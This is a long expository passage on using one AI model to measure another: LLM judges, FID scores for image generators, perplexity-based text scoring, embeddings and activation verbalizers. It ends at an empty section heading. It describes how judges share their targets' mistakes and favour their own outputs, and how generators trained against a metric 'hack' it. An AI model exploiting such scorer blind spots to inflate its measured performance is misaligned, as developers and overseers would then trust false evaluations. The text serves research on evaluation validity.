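# Reading one AI model through another: what the reader distorts and when its readings can be trusted

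## Readers, targets and the ways a reading goes wrong

Researchers and companies often use one AI system to study another. For example, a language model may grade another model's answers, or people may compare image generators using measurements from an image classifier. The practice has spread because models write more than people have time to read, and because a model's internals are numbers that nobody can read directly. Any result depends on both the model being studied and the model measuring it, and separating their contributions takes some work.

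Suppose a laboratory wants to know how a model T's answers differ from those of its competitors. It collects every model's answers to the same thousand prompts and asks a model R to describe how T's differ. T is the *target*, R is the *reader*, and whatever R produces about T (a score, a list of numbers, a paragraph) is a *reading*. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison between Grok-4 and nine other frontier models in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal numbers into labelled concepts. The top finding was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than the others, by about 20 percentage points.

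That is only partly a fact about Grok-4. It also depends on Llama having an internal concept that fits the habit, and on another language model that checked each answer for the habit. If Grok-4 had some other habit with no entry in the dictionary of concepts, the comparison would have missed it.

### What a language model computes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a list of numbers for each token. Such a list is called an *activation*, and people who study the inside of a model usually work with activations.

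A model's next-token probabilities can also be used to score text that someone else wrote. The *log-likelihood* of a text under a model is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, is about −4.6. Values nearer zero mean that the text was more predictable to the model. A different model will generally assign different probabilities to the same tokens, so a log-likelihood depends on both the text and the model reading it.

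An *embedding* is a single list of numbers for a whole text or image. Developers usually train embedding models to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The standard measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which for two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so length does not affect the score. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 although the second is twice as long, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

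### Four distortions

A reader has a *blind spot* where it gives two different outputs the same or nearly the same reading. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that many text encoders give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" high cosine similarity. Encoders can also miss differences between numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the figure (a 20% stake, a 5% stake), and the test was whether the correct answer's embedding lay closer to the question's. The models picked the right answer 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. A laboratory that used such a reader to compare two models' financial summaries could easily conclude that the summaries agree when one has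 the figures wrong.

*Similarity bias* occurs when a reader judges a target more favourably because the two are alike. Self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own output, is the extreme case. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judging without an answer key marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Shared mistakes are enough to explain such a result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge without an answer key falls back on its own answer, so it passes a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are also common. On one leaderboard, when two models both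 answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random.

The third distortion, *filling in*, occurs when the reader supplies content from its own knowledge and presents it as a fact about the target. It matters most for verbalizers, which are language models that put another model's activations into words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer on biographies of invented people, then gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. Faithful descriptions should have scored zero on questions about these people. With one method, the verbalizer named their favourite foods correctly 45% of the time, which it could only have done from its own knowledge.

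Finally, the *method used to align two models* can itself create matches or differences. Activations from different models do not share a coordinate system, so researchers have to learn a translation between them or train the reader to accept another model's activations. In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed the verbalizer but kept the same target, a Llama model with eight billion parameters. A verbalizer from the same Llama model answered 79% of questions about countries' currencies correctly, while a Ministral model trained to read the target's activations got none right. Because the target was the same in both cases, this drop is not evidence about what it represents.

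The opposite failure is a match that is too easy to achieve. A linear translation between activations of 4,096 numbers, fitted on 4,000 example texts, has enough adjustable coefficients to reproduce the second model's activations on those texts exactly. It could fit random numbers in their place equally well. Only testing the translation on texts outside the fitting set can expose this.

### What the reader has discarded

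If a reader entirely loses the difference between two answers, no later analysis of its output can recover it. Suppose a reader f gives two different answers, x and y, the same vector, so that f(x) = f(y). Any later step g, whether a clustering, a statistical test or a second language model, starts from that vector and must treat the two answers alike, because g(f(x)) = g(f(y)). More data does not help, since the reader also gives both answers in each new pair of this kind the same vector. The only remedy is to go back to the original answers with a different reader.

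Researchers sometimes discard information deliberately. When Jiang and colleagues label data with their method, they record only whether each concept occurs in a document. An answer that hedges once therefore gets the same entry for hedging as one that hedges in every sentence, and no statistic computed from the entries can distinguish them.

Real embeddings seldom coincide exactly, though. Two vectors may differ slightly in a direction that cosine similarity hardly registers. The information is then present but unused, which is much better than if it were missing. This seems to happen with negation in models that embed images and captions in one shared space. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a caption shifts its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in broadly the same direction for different concepts, yet the similarity score fails to use the shift. *When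 Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such a direction in CLIP, a widely used model of this type whose image search otherwise ignores negated words. Pushing the embeddings along that direction made searches account for negation without retraining.

Embedding models seem to do worse with physical quantities. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". In the two models they examined most closely, 2.5 meters lay closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, presumably because the strings look more alike. To check whether the vectors were good and cosine similarity was just a poor way of reading them, they fitted a linear probe, a simple regression that can give more weight to the entries that carry the quantity, and tested it on held-out phrases. Average agreement with true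 physical distance rose from 33 to 36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect ordering, and no model passed 52. A more flexible probe might find more, but calling a blind spot harmless because the information is still somewhere in the vectors requires a probe that finds it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Most readings are used to judge whether T is better than a rival, or different from it. A reader can be badly wrong and still be useful for this comparison, provided that it is wrong about T and its rival in the same way.

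Take two systems that each answer 70% of questions correctly. A reader that adds 5 points to both reports 75% and 75%. Both figures are false and the tie survives. A reader that adds 5 points only to the first reports 75% against 70%, and the first system now has a lead that does not exist. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, states the general rule, which epidemiologists have long known from diagnostic tests that err more in one group of patients than in another. If b is the number of points by which the reader overstates a system, then

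reported difference − true difference = b(first) − b(second).

A larger test does not correct the second reader's distortion. With 100 questions per system, a gap of 5 points is smaller than its standard error, and a careful analyst would ignore it. The same gap is about eight standard errors with 10,000 questions per system, so the false lead looks conclusive. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about evaluations that use a language model as judge, where more tasks reduce random variation but not systematic distortion.

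A reader with the same error rates on two systems can still raise their scores by different amounts. Suppose it passes one wrong answer in six and never fails a right one. A system that is right 70% of the time has 30 wrong answers per hundred, so it gains 5 points. A system that is right 40% of the time has 60, so it gains 10, and the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 25. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that when the error rates are equal, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by J, the share of right answers the reader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Here J is 1 − 1/6, or five sixths. When J is positive but below 1, the better system stays ahead by a smaller margin.

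When the reader's error rates differ between systems, the error can widen or narrow the measured gap. It reverses the systems' order when the target-specific part opposes the true gap and exceeds J times its size. For the reader just described and two systems 2 points apart, a target-specific error of somewhat under 2 points is enough. Close comparisons are therefore the easiest to reverse, and they are also the ones developers mostly care about when they compare a new version with the last.

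Real LLM judges show both patterns. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade the reasoning of two smaller models on questions with known answers.

| Subject | Model | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 12B | 73.8% | 77.6% | +3.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 82.2% | +8.7 |
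| Law | Gemma 3 12B | 33.4% | 72.3% | +38.9 |
| Law | Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 69.8% | +39.0 |

In mathematics, the judge's scores were off by less than 10 points, but they put Qwen almost 5 points ahead when the models were nearly tied. In law, the judge more than doubled both scores but got the gap nearly right, at 2.5 points instead of 2.6. Fiedler attributes the law result to coincidence, and the rule above supports this. The judge's J in law was below 0.2 for both models, so equal error rates would have shrunk the gap to about half a point. The gap stayed close to its true size because unequal errors happened to offset one another.

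Some of a judge's errors depend on the target. Li compared successive versions of coding agents, whose work can be checked by running tests, and found a detectable target-specific component of error in 32 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges rank the same nine systems on 4,000 pairs of answers that people had already voted on. Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.17 for one judge to 0.89 for two others. With only nine systems, some of that spread could be chance, but three of the five judges also favoured systems from their own provider more than the human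 voters did, which is hard to attribute to noise.

A single accuracy figure for the reader will not show any of this, because it averages over the targets. The same is true when comparing two ways of prompting rather than two models. Crayton examined an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 0.92 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another. One apparent effect of 9.3 points fell to 2.3 when a second language model relabelled the same responses, and the smaller figure was compatible with no effect. The relabelling model is also a reader, so 2.3 cannot be taken as the true effect either.

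The subtraction rule covers errors that add to a score. Blind spots and filling in often replace information about the target instead, and comparing targets doesn't remove that kind of error, even when it is the same for all of them. If a verbalizer uses its own knowledge to describe every target, for example, the descriptions omit the targets' real differences. A finding of "no difference" therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as a finding that one target scores higher.

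### The cases

The nine cases below fall into two groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division between behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, and mechanistic study, which examines its activations and parameters.

The first six cases are about reading a model's outputs. They cover using a classifier's features to score generated images, scoring text by its log-likelihood under another model, using language models as judges, using panels of judges and correcting scores with human labels, comparing two models' answers with text embeddings, and describing those answers with sparse features. The remaining three cases are about reading a model's internals. They cover verbalizers, readers that share the target's weights, and attempts to move or match features between models.

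## Scoring generated images with an image classifier's features

A good image generator makes realistic pictures that cover the full variety of its training images. People can judge realism by looking at single images, but they can't judge variety by looking through 50,000. Since 2017 researchers have mostly compared generators with a score called the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). The target is the generator, and the reader is Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories from a collection called ImageNet.

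### Computing the distance

A researcher runs about 50,000 real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3. The category that the network finally outputs is of no interest here. The researcher keeps the 2,048 numbers from the layer just before it, so each image becomes a point in 2,048 dimensions and each set of images becomes a cloud of points. The next step is to fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to each cloud. A Gaussian has a mean m, which is its centre, and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. If m and C belong to the real images and m′ and C′ to the generated ones, then

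FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the two centres. The second compares the spreads, where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the exponent ½ means a matrix square root. A lower score is better, and zero means the two Gaussians are identical.

If the network produced only one feature per image, the formula would reduce to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where s and s′ are standard deviations. Suppose the real images average 5 on this feature with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A second generator that gives half its images a value of 3 and the other half a value of 7 also has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so its distance is zero, although it never produces the values around 5 that may be the most common among real images. Doubling every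 feature value would raise the first generator's distance from 2 to 8 without any change to the images, so distances computed with different networks are not on a common scale.

### ImageNet categories in the score

Inception-v3 was trained to classify objects, and its training did not reward keeping information that doesn't help with that task. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that the 2,048 features used to compute FID are only one linear step away from the network's category scores, so they correspond almost directly to ImageNet categories.

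ImageNet has no category for people or faces. When the researchers mapped which regions of generated portraits most influenced FID, the regions were mostly outside the face and matched the places where the classifier had detected a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. The maps for generated cats made more sense, since ImageNet has several categories of cat.

This suggested a way to lower FID without improving any image. In one experiment, the researchers sorted real portraits by the classifier's top category and then picked generated portraits in the same proportions. In another, they searched for sampling weights over 250,000 generated portraits that minimised FID, then drew 50,000 images with them. The generator, StyleGAN2, stayed the same in both. They also recomputed the distance with features from three other networks, because a real improvement should show up there too.

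| Network supplying the features | What it learned to do | Change after matching top categories | Change after optimising the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Name ImageNet objects | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Name ImageNet objects | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Group images without category labels | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | −0.7% | −4.3% |

The second experiment lowered FID from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a breakthrough, but the selected images did not look clearly better. Across five image collections, the same procedure lowered FID by 42 to 72% but the CLIP-based distance by only 4 to 11%. Much of the false improvement carried over to ResNet-50, which is a different network from Inception-v3 but learned the same task. A second reader with similar training is therefore a weak check on the first.

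In another comparison, CLIP's distance differed by about 40% between StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN, whose quality visibly differed, which suggests that it is not simply insensitive. The comparison also shows how FID can mislead without anyone gaming it. Both models are *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. In Projected FastGAN, this second network starts from features learned on ImageNet. At roughly equal FID, Projected FastGAN's portraits had many more distorted faces than StyleGAN2's. Its generator had learned from a network related to the one used to compute FID, and this seems to have lowered its FID by more than the quality of its images justified.

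Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID reliable for following a single training run or comparing minor variations of one generator. This fits the rule about errors that cancel, because the reader is likely to distort two versions of the same system in similar ways, but less likely to do so for systems with different designs.

### Human judgments and a replacement reader

A year later, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues ran the largest test of whether such distortions affect published rankings, reported in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). They collected 100,000 images from each of 41 generators, covering four image collections, and scored them with 17 metrics. They also paid over 1,000 people to judge, one image at a time, whether each was real or generated, and gathered 207,000 responses. They measured realism by the *human error rate*, the share of images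 that people misclassified, so a higher rate means more convincing images.

On the three high-resolution collections, none of the common metrics computed from Inception features correlated strongly with human error. *Diffusion models*, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, produced the most realistic images on three of the four collections and matched GANs on the fourth, a collection of faces. Yet FID often ranked them below GANs. Because the reader's error depended on the type of generator, it does not cancel when the two types are compared.

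FID also measures variety, which the human test does not, so diffusion models might have received worse scores because their images were realistic but repetitive. Stein and colleagues checked this with a separate measure of diversity within each ImageNet category. GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the diversity of the real images less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet had a better FID, so diversity does not explain the ranking. They also found no sign that people were dismissing rare real images as fake. On the larger collections, the best-scoring models were not just reproducing training images, although the checks could not rule out that a model was combining parts of several.

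They proposed keeping the formula and replacing the reader with DINOv2, a network trained on many photographs without category labels. Distances computed from DINOv2 features matched human judgment much better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used SwAV and a small version of CLIP as checks, but both tracked human judgment poorly. Their conclusion still holds, because they needed readers that did not depend on ImageNet categories and they also inspected the images. But a small change in the CLIP distance is weaker evidence of unchanged quality than it first appeared.

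### A better reader outside ordinary photographs

In *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network with broader training than Inception's would avoid any problems caused by Inception's training. They compared Projected FastGAN with DDGAN, which combines diffusion with adversarial training, on celebrity portraits and photographs of crops with nutrient deficiencies, and asked people to judge the results.

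| Images | Generator | FID (lower is better) | DINOv2 distance (lower is better) | Human error rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Projected FastGAN | 6.4 | 686 | 20.0% |
| Faces | DDGAN | 7.6 | 200 | 32.5% |
| Crops | Projected FastGAN | 4.7 | 172 | 50% |
| Crops | DDGAN | 26.2 | 233 | 57% |

The DINOv2 distance corrects FID's ranking on faces, but on crops both distances favour the generator that people found less realistic. The human margin for crops is only seven points, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for faces. Veeramacheneni and colleagues suspect that DINOv2's training data included few agricultural images, but they could not check because the data is not public.

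Selecting images affected the DINOv2 distance much less than it affected FID. A selection that cut FID by about half changed the DINOv2 distance by about 2%. Switching to DINOv2 therefore fixes most of the ImageNet problem, but the score still depends on the data DINOv2 was trained on.

Another option is to train the reader on the right kind of image. When the same researchers retrained Inception to recognise 40 facial attributes in celebrity photos, its face ranking flipped to match people's. Retraining on crops failed, probably because there were only 3,600 images. The researchers instead proposed a metric that uses no learned network and compares images by their content at different spatial frequencies. Its rankings matched people's on both collections, though the researchers designed the metric and chose the tests.

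Even a large network trained on medical images may not give reliable scores for generated medical images. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) compared distances from networks trained on ImageNet with distances from networks trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images. It reports that the ImageNet-based distances mostly agreed with one another and with expert ratings, while the RadImageNet-based distances were unstable and contradicted the expert ratings. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) instead uses hand-defined measurements of medical images, and reports better agreement with radiologists' preferences than either kind of network gave.

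Several specialist networks are available for pathology images, which are microscope slides of tissue, and they disagree. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared Inception with five of them. The researchers first split one collection of real slides into two halves and measured the distance between the halves, which ideally would be zero. The distance ranged from 5.9 to 175.2, depending only on the network. This is a *control reading*, which repeats the measurement where the effect of interest cannot be present, to show how much of the result the reader produces by itself. Part of the distance comes from the finite number of images, and the rest of the variation comes from the scale of each network's features.

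Dividing each network's distances by its own control reading makes the six networks' results more comparable. In a comparison between the team's in-house collection and slides from a public archive, this reduced the relative spread of the results by 58%. The difference between the collections was still 16 to 17 times the control reading for three networks and 7 to 8 times for the other three. The relative spread fell by 89% for comparisons within one collection, but that is a less fair test because it divides one real-against-real distance by another.

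Rescaling also cannot show which generator is better, because it divides both generators' distances by the same number. Bhat and colleagues scored two generators of tissue images, PixCell and CytoSyn, using several networks. With a specialist network called CONCH, CytoSyn scored much better, at 1.42 against 2.52 (lower is better). With Inception, PixCell scored better, at 1.96 against 2.14. CytoSyn scored better with all five specialist networks, though the gap was tiny with one of them. Two pathologists also ranked altered slides by their similarity to an original, and their rankings agreed almost perfectly with those of three networks, including Inception. But those slides differed in staining, focus and compression, so the agreement does not show which network's scores are accurate for generated tissue.

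### Training a generator against the reader

Until recently, FID influenced generators only indirectly, through researchers keeping the designs that scored well. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues showed in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* how to train a generator directly on FID. Sample size had been the obstacle, because a training step handles about 1,000 images, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Yang and colleagues kept running averages of the feature statistics over many steps and adjusted the generator only through the newest batch. Training with these averages lowered one small generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas training with single-batch statistics raised it to 3.84.

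Their best generator reached an FID of 0.72, where lower is better. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, because FID here measures distance from the training photographs and the two sets differ slightly. Taken literally, these scores mean the generated images were more like real photographs than other real photographs were. But in a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, even the strongest generator tested lost to real images.

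The team trained copies of the small generator against different readers and scored each copy with every reader, to see how far an improvement on one reader carried over to the others. They divided each distance by the validation photographs' distance, so 1 means the generated images are as close to the training images as real photographs are. SigLIP in the table is another network that learned from images and their captions.

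| Reader used in training | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Each copy scores best with the reader it was trained against. The Inception-trained copy's distance is half that of real photographs on Inception's features, but 21 times that of real photographs on CLIP's. DINOv2 is a better training signal because it brings larger improvements on SigLIP and CLIP, but the copy trained with it is still about 2 times as far away as real photographs on DINOv2's features and about 16 times as far on CLIP's. The copies trained with DINOv2 and SigLIP also had worse FIDs than the starting point, even though the objects in their pictures had better structure.

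Optimising the distance can still improve pictures. In the human study, people preferred the generators further trained against Inception, SigLIP and another network, MAE, together over the originals in all three generator families. But optimising a narrow score too hard can make pictures worse. In a deliberate stress test on Inception-based scores, Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold. FID still improved from its starting value of 3.31 to 2.09, but the average ratio over six readers rose from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images developed unnatural colours and obvious artifacts.

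In August 2026, Gao, Zhou and colleagues named this failure *Fréchet hacking* in *AdvFD*. In their simplest demonstration, they left the generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every generated image. The pattern they found made the images visibly worse but lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Something similar happened during ordinary training against Inception. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, one generator's distance on Inception features fell by 29.4% while its distance on CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

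Training against several readers reduces the effect but does not remove it. For one generator trained against SigLIP, Inception and MAE, the published averages imply that the mean ratio on those three networks fell from about 16.2 to 2.6 (84%). On three networks held out of training, it fell from 15.06 to 8.45 (44%). The held-out figures better indicate how much the generator improved.

Gao and colleagues' remedy was to let one reader change during training. Their method alternates between adjusting the generator to shrink the distance and adjusting an additional network to enlarge it, so that a difference the network misses at one stage can count later. It also rescales that network's features by their spread on real images, because otherwise the network could enlarge the distance just by multiplying its features, as in the doubling example above. The held-out average fell from 8.45 to 6.03,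 which is still six times the distance of real photographs. Adding the same network in frozen form raised the average slightly, to 8.71, so the improvement came from the adaptation. However, the frozen network was another copy of Inception, which was already among the readers, so the experiment gives little evidence about adding a frozen network with very different training.

### Splitting the distance into directions

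All of these tests change the reader and watch the total. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, published in October, instead divided the total into parts. FID equals the average squared distance that points would have to move to turn the real images' Gaussian into the generated images' Gaussian by the most economical route. If T(x) is where the point x ends up, the part of the distance that lies along a direction w of length 1 is

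FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²],

where E is the average over the real images' Gaussian. By Pythagoras' theorem, the parts along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole. If every point moves 3 units along one axis and 1 along another, for instance, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10, and the first axis accounts for 90% of it.

Lee and Kim used this to study an oddity in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used generator. Giving it more noise-removal steps improves its pictures according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, but worsens its FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A single direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the FID at 50 steps, and for two thirds of the increase in FID as the number of steps rose. To interpret the direction, they used CLIP to sort images by 24 photographic concepts and looked for the combination that fitted best.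 The main concept in that combination was simplicity of composition. COCO's photographs are often cluttered, while the generator tends to produce a single clean subject, and this tendency grows with more steps.

The name for this direction also came from a model, and it fit well but not exactly (a cosine similarity of 0.74). With DINOv2 features, the largest direction had the same interpretation but a looser fit (0.41), so the difference is unlikely to be an artifact of the Inception features. The generator's pictures are simpler than COCO's, and a better reader model would still detect that. The mistake is to treat the distance as a measure of picture quality.

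The method can also correct an accepted explanation for a score. Researchers use a similar distance to score computer-generated protein structures, and its designers had attributed generators' poor scores partly to a lack of beta sheets, a common structural element. Lee and Kim examined a generator that left beta sheets out of 58% of its proteins. The direction separating beta sheets from the alternative, alpha helices, accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while a direction associated with overly regular structures accounted for 66%.

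For video, they made real clips flicker by adding blur that changed from frame to frame. With features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, the ten main directions associated with flicker accounted for 27% of the distance from the original clips. With features from VideoMAE-v2, which learned from video without labels, the figure was 61%, so a developer trying to remove flicker would learn much more from VideoMAE-v2. But the decomposition can only divide up differences that appear in the chosen network's features. Gao and colleagues' noise pattern spoiled the images but lowered FID, so the decomposition would, on balance, show it as an improvement.

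## Scoring text by how predictable another model finds it

FID needs thousands of images to produce one score, but a log-likelihood can score a single text. Using it to measure quality assumes that competent writing is predictable to a model trained on a lot of it. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes two versions. One scores the text alone and often serves as a check on fluency. The other scores the text given its input, such as a translation given the original sentence, and uses a second translation model as the reader.

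Researchers report the result either as an average log-likelihood per token or as *perplexity*, which is e raised to minus that average and is lower for more predictable text. If the reader gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each token 1/4.

### What the average score measures

Take a single prompt. Let T(y) be the probability that the target answers with the text y, and R(y) the probability that the reader gives to the same text. The *surprise* of y is −ln R(y), measured in nats. Over many answers from the target, the average surprise approaches

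−Σ T(y) ln R(y) = −Σ T(y) ln T(y) + Σ T(y) ln(T(y)/R(y)),

where the sums run over all possible texts. The two sides are equal because ln R(y) = ln T(y) − ln(T(y)/R(y)).

The first term on the right is the target's *entropy*, which is zero for a system that always gives the same answer and grows as the answers become more varied. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the target from the reader, which is zero when the two give every text the same probability and positive otherwise. Neither term measures quality, so the score tracks quality only to the extent that good text is also the text R expects.

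For example, suppose an answer has two equally good phrasings, A and B, and R gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

| System | Share of answers using A | Entropy | Divergence from R | Average surprise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 100% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Matches R | 70% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Has the reverse habit | 30% | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

All three systems should get the same score. The last two are equally varied, so their scores differ only because one diverges more from R, which is a very simple form of similarity bias. But similarity does not explain why the first system scores best, since its habits differ from R's. It scores better than a perfect copy of R because its output has no variety.

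A system therefore gets the best possible score by always outputting the text to which R assigns the highest probability. R itself gets that score only if it does the same instead of sampling. A developer could also improve a target's score by lowering its *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, even if the answers got no better.

This derivation uses the total surprise of each text. Most metrics divide that total by the number of tokens, so length also affects the score when answers differ in length.

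### Grading one generator with another

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argued in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that any metric that needs only the input and the output is itself a generator, because it scores every possible output and one can search for the highest-scoring one. A competing system cannot score higher than that output, even if its own output is better.

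Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a multilingual translation model. Searching for that model's most probable translations gave the highest Prism-src scores in every language pair tested, but those translations were only average according to BLEURT, a metric that compares translations with human ones.

In one German sentence, a man is not ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means "cat", and the search produced a translation in which he "has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this translation −0.4 and the correct human translation −1.6, where values nearer zero are better. Across the German-to-English test set, only one translation system scored worse than the human translators. The derivation suggests why, since human translators probably vary more than a translation model and have different habits.

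Deutsch and colleagues also found that a system's similarity to the search output correlated at 0.95 with its Prism-src score. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because better systems will tend to resemble the search output anyway if that output is reasonably good. An earlier analysis by Agrawal and colleagues had found no sign that such similarity raised systems above their place in human rankings. Deutsch and colleagues replied that the bias exists even if it did not harm those rankings. Ito and colleagues still considered it an open question whether a weaker translation model can reliably rank stronger ones.

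A year later, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested 20 readers built on BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere models, all long outdated. The same models wrote summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections, and each reader scored all the summaries. This helps separate self-preference from quality, since a better summariser should score well with every reader, while self-preference should appear only where reader and writer match.

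Readers tended to inflate the scores of their own model's summaries. The effect was strongest when the reader and writer had the same size and fine-tuning, and when the reader scored a summary against the article instead of a human-written summary. In a smaller set, experts rated BART's and T5's summaries almost equally, at 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5, but BART-based and GPT-based readers favoured BART, while some T5-based readers favoured T5.

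Length complicates these results because many BART-based and GPT-based readers scored longer summaries higher, and BART models produced some of the longest. Shared training data also affected scores. T5 readers fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of one-sentence summaries, scored summaries from BART models fine-tuned on XSUM higher than those from plain T5 models. The higher scores could reflect a familiar style or just shorter summaries, but either way they follow the training data rather than the model family.

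### Retrievers and the low-perplexity account

Predictability may also affect readers that never compute a likelihood. A *dense retriever*, which many search systems use to find relevant documents, turns the query and every document into embeddings and ranks the documents by how well their embeddings match the query's. When researchers mix human-written passages with machine rewrites that keep the same meaning, retrievers often rank the rewrites higher, a tendency called *source bias*.

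Researchers can measure a retriever's preference for human or machine text by scoring one ranking twice, first counting only human-written passages as correct and then only machine-written ones. The *relative gap* is the first score minus the second, as a percentage of their average, so a negative gap means the retriever favoured machine text. A retriever called ANCE scored 15.3 and 24.7 on one collection, a relative gap of −47%.

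Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attributed source bias to low perplexity. Most of these retrievers start as language models trained to fill in missing words. Under several simplifying assumptions, Wang and colleagues proved that changing a document's embedding to make its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that training for retrieval leaves the embeddings compatible with the layer that originally predicted words. On this account, source bias is inherent in such retrievers. Researchers have offered a similar explanation for language-model judges that overrate their own answers.

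They supported the account with three kinds of evidence. First, they had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures produced less predictable text, and the retriever's average relevance score fell as average perplexity rose, with correlations below −0.8 on three collections. Human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions. But temperature also changes word choice and style, so the correlation cannot show whether the retriever responds to those or to perplexity.

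The second piece of evidence was a regression intended to isolate the effect of perplexity. It predicted a document's perplexity from its source, human or machine, and then used that prediction to explain the document's relevance score. Ten of 18 estimates were statistically significant, all of them negative.

With only two sources, however, this method amounts to dividing the average difference in relevance score by the average difference in perplexity. If rewrites score 2 points higher and their perplexity is 4 lower, the estimate is −0.5, whatever caused the difference in score. The calculation assumes that a document's source affects its score only through perplexity, which is the point in dispute.

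Finally, they used the estimated effect to correct the scores. The correction reduced or reversed source bias in most tests, but subtracting almost anything that differs between human and machine text could do the same. It also overshot badly in some tests. On a collection of scientific papers, it moved ANCE's relative gap from −1.6% to +26.3%.

### Retrievers before and after training

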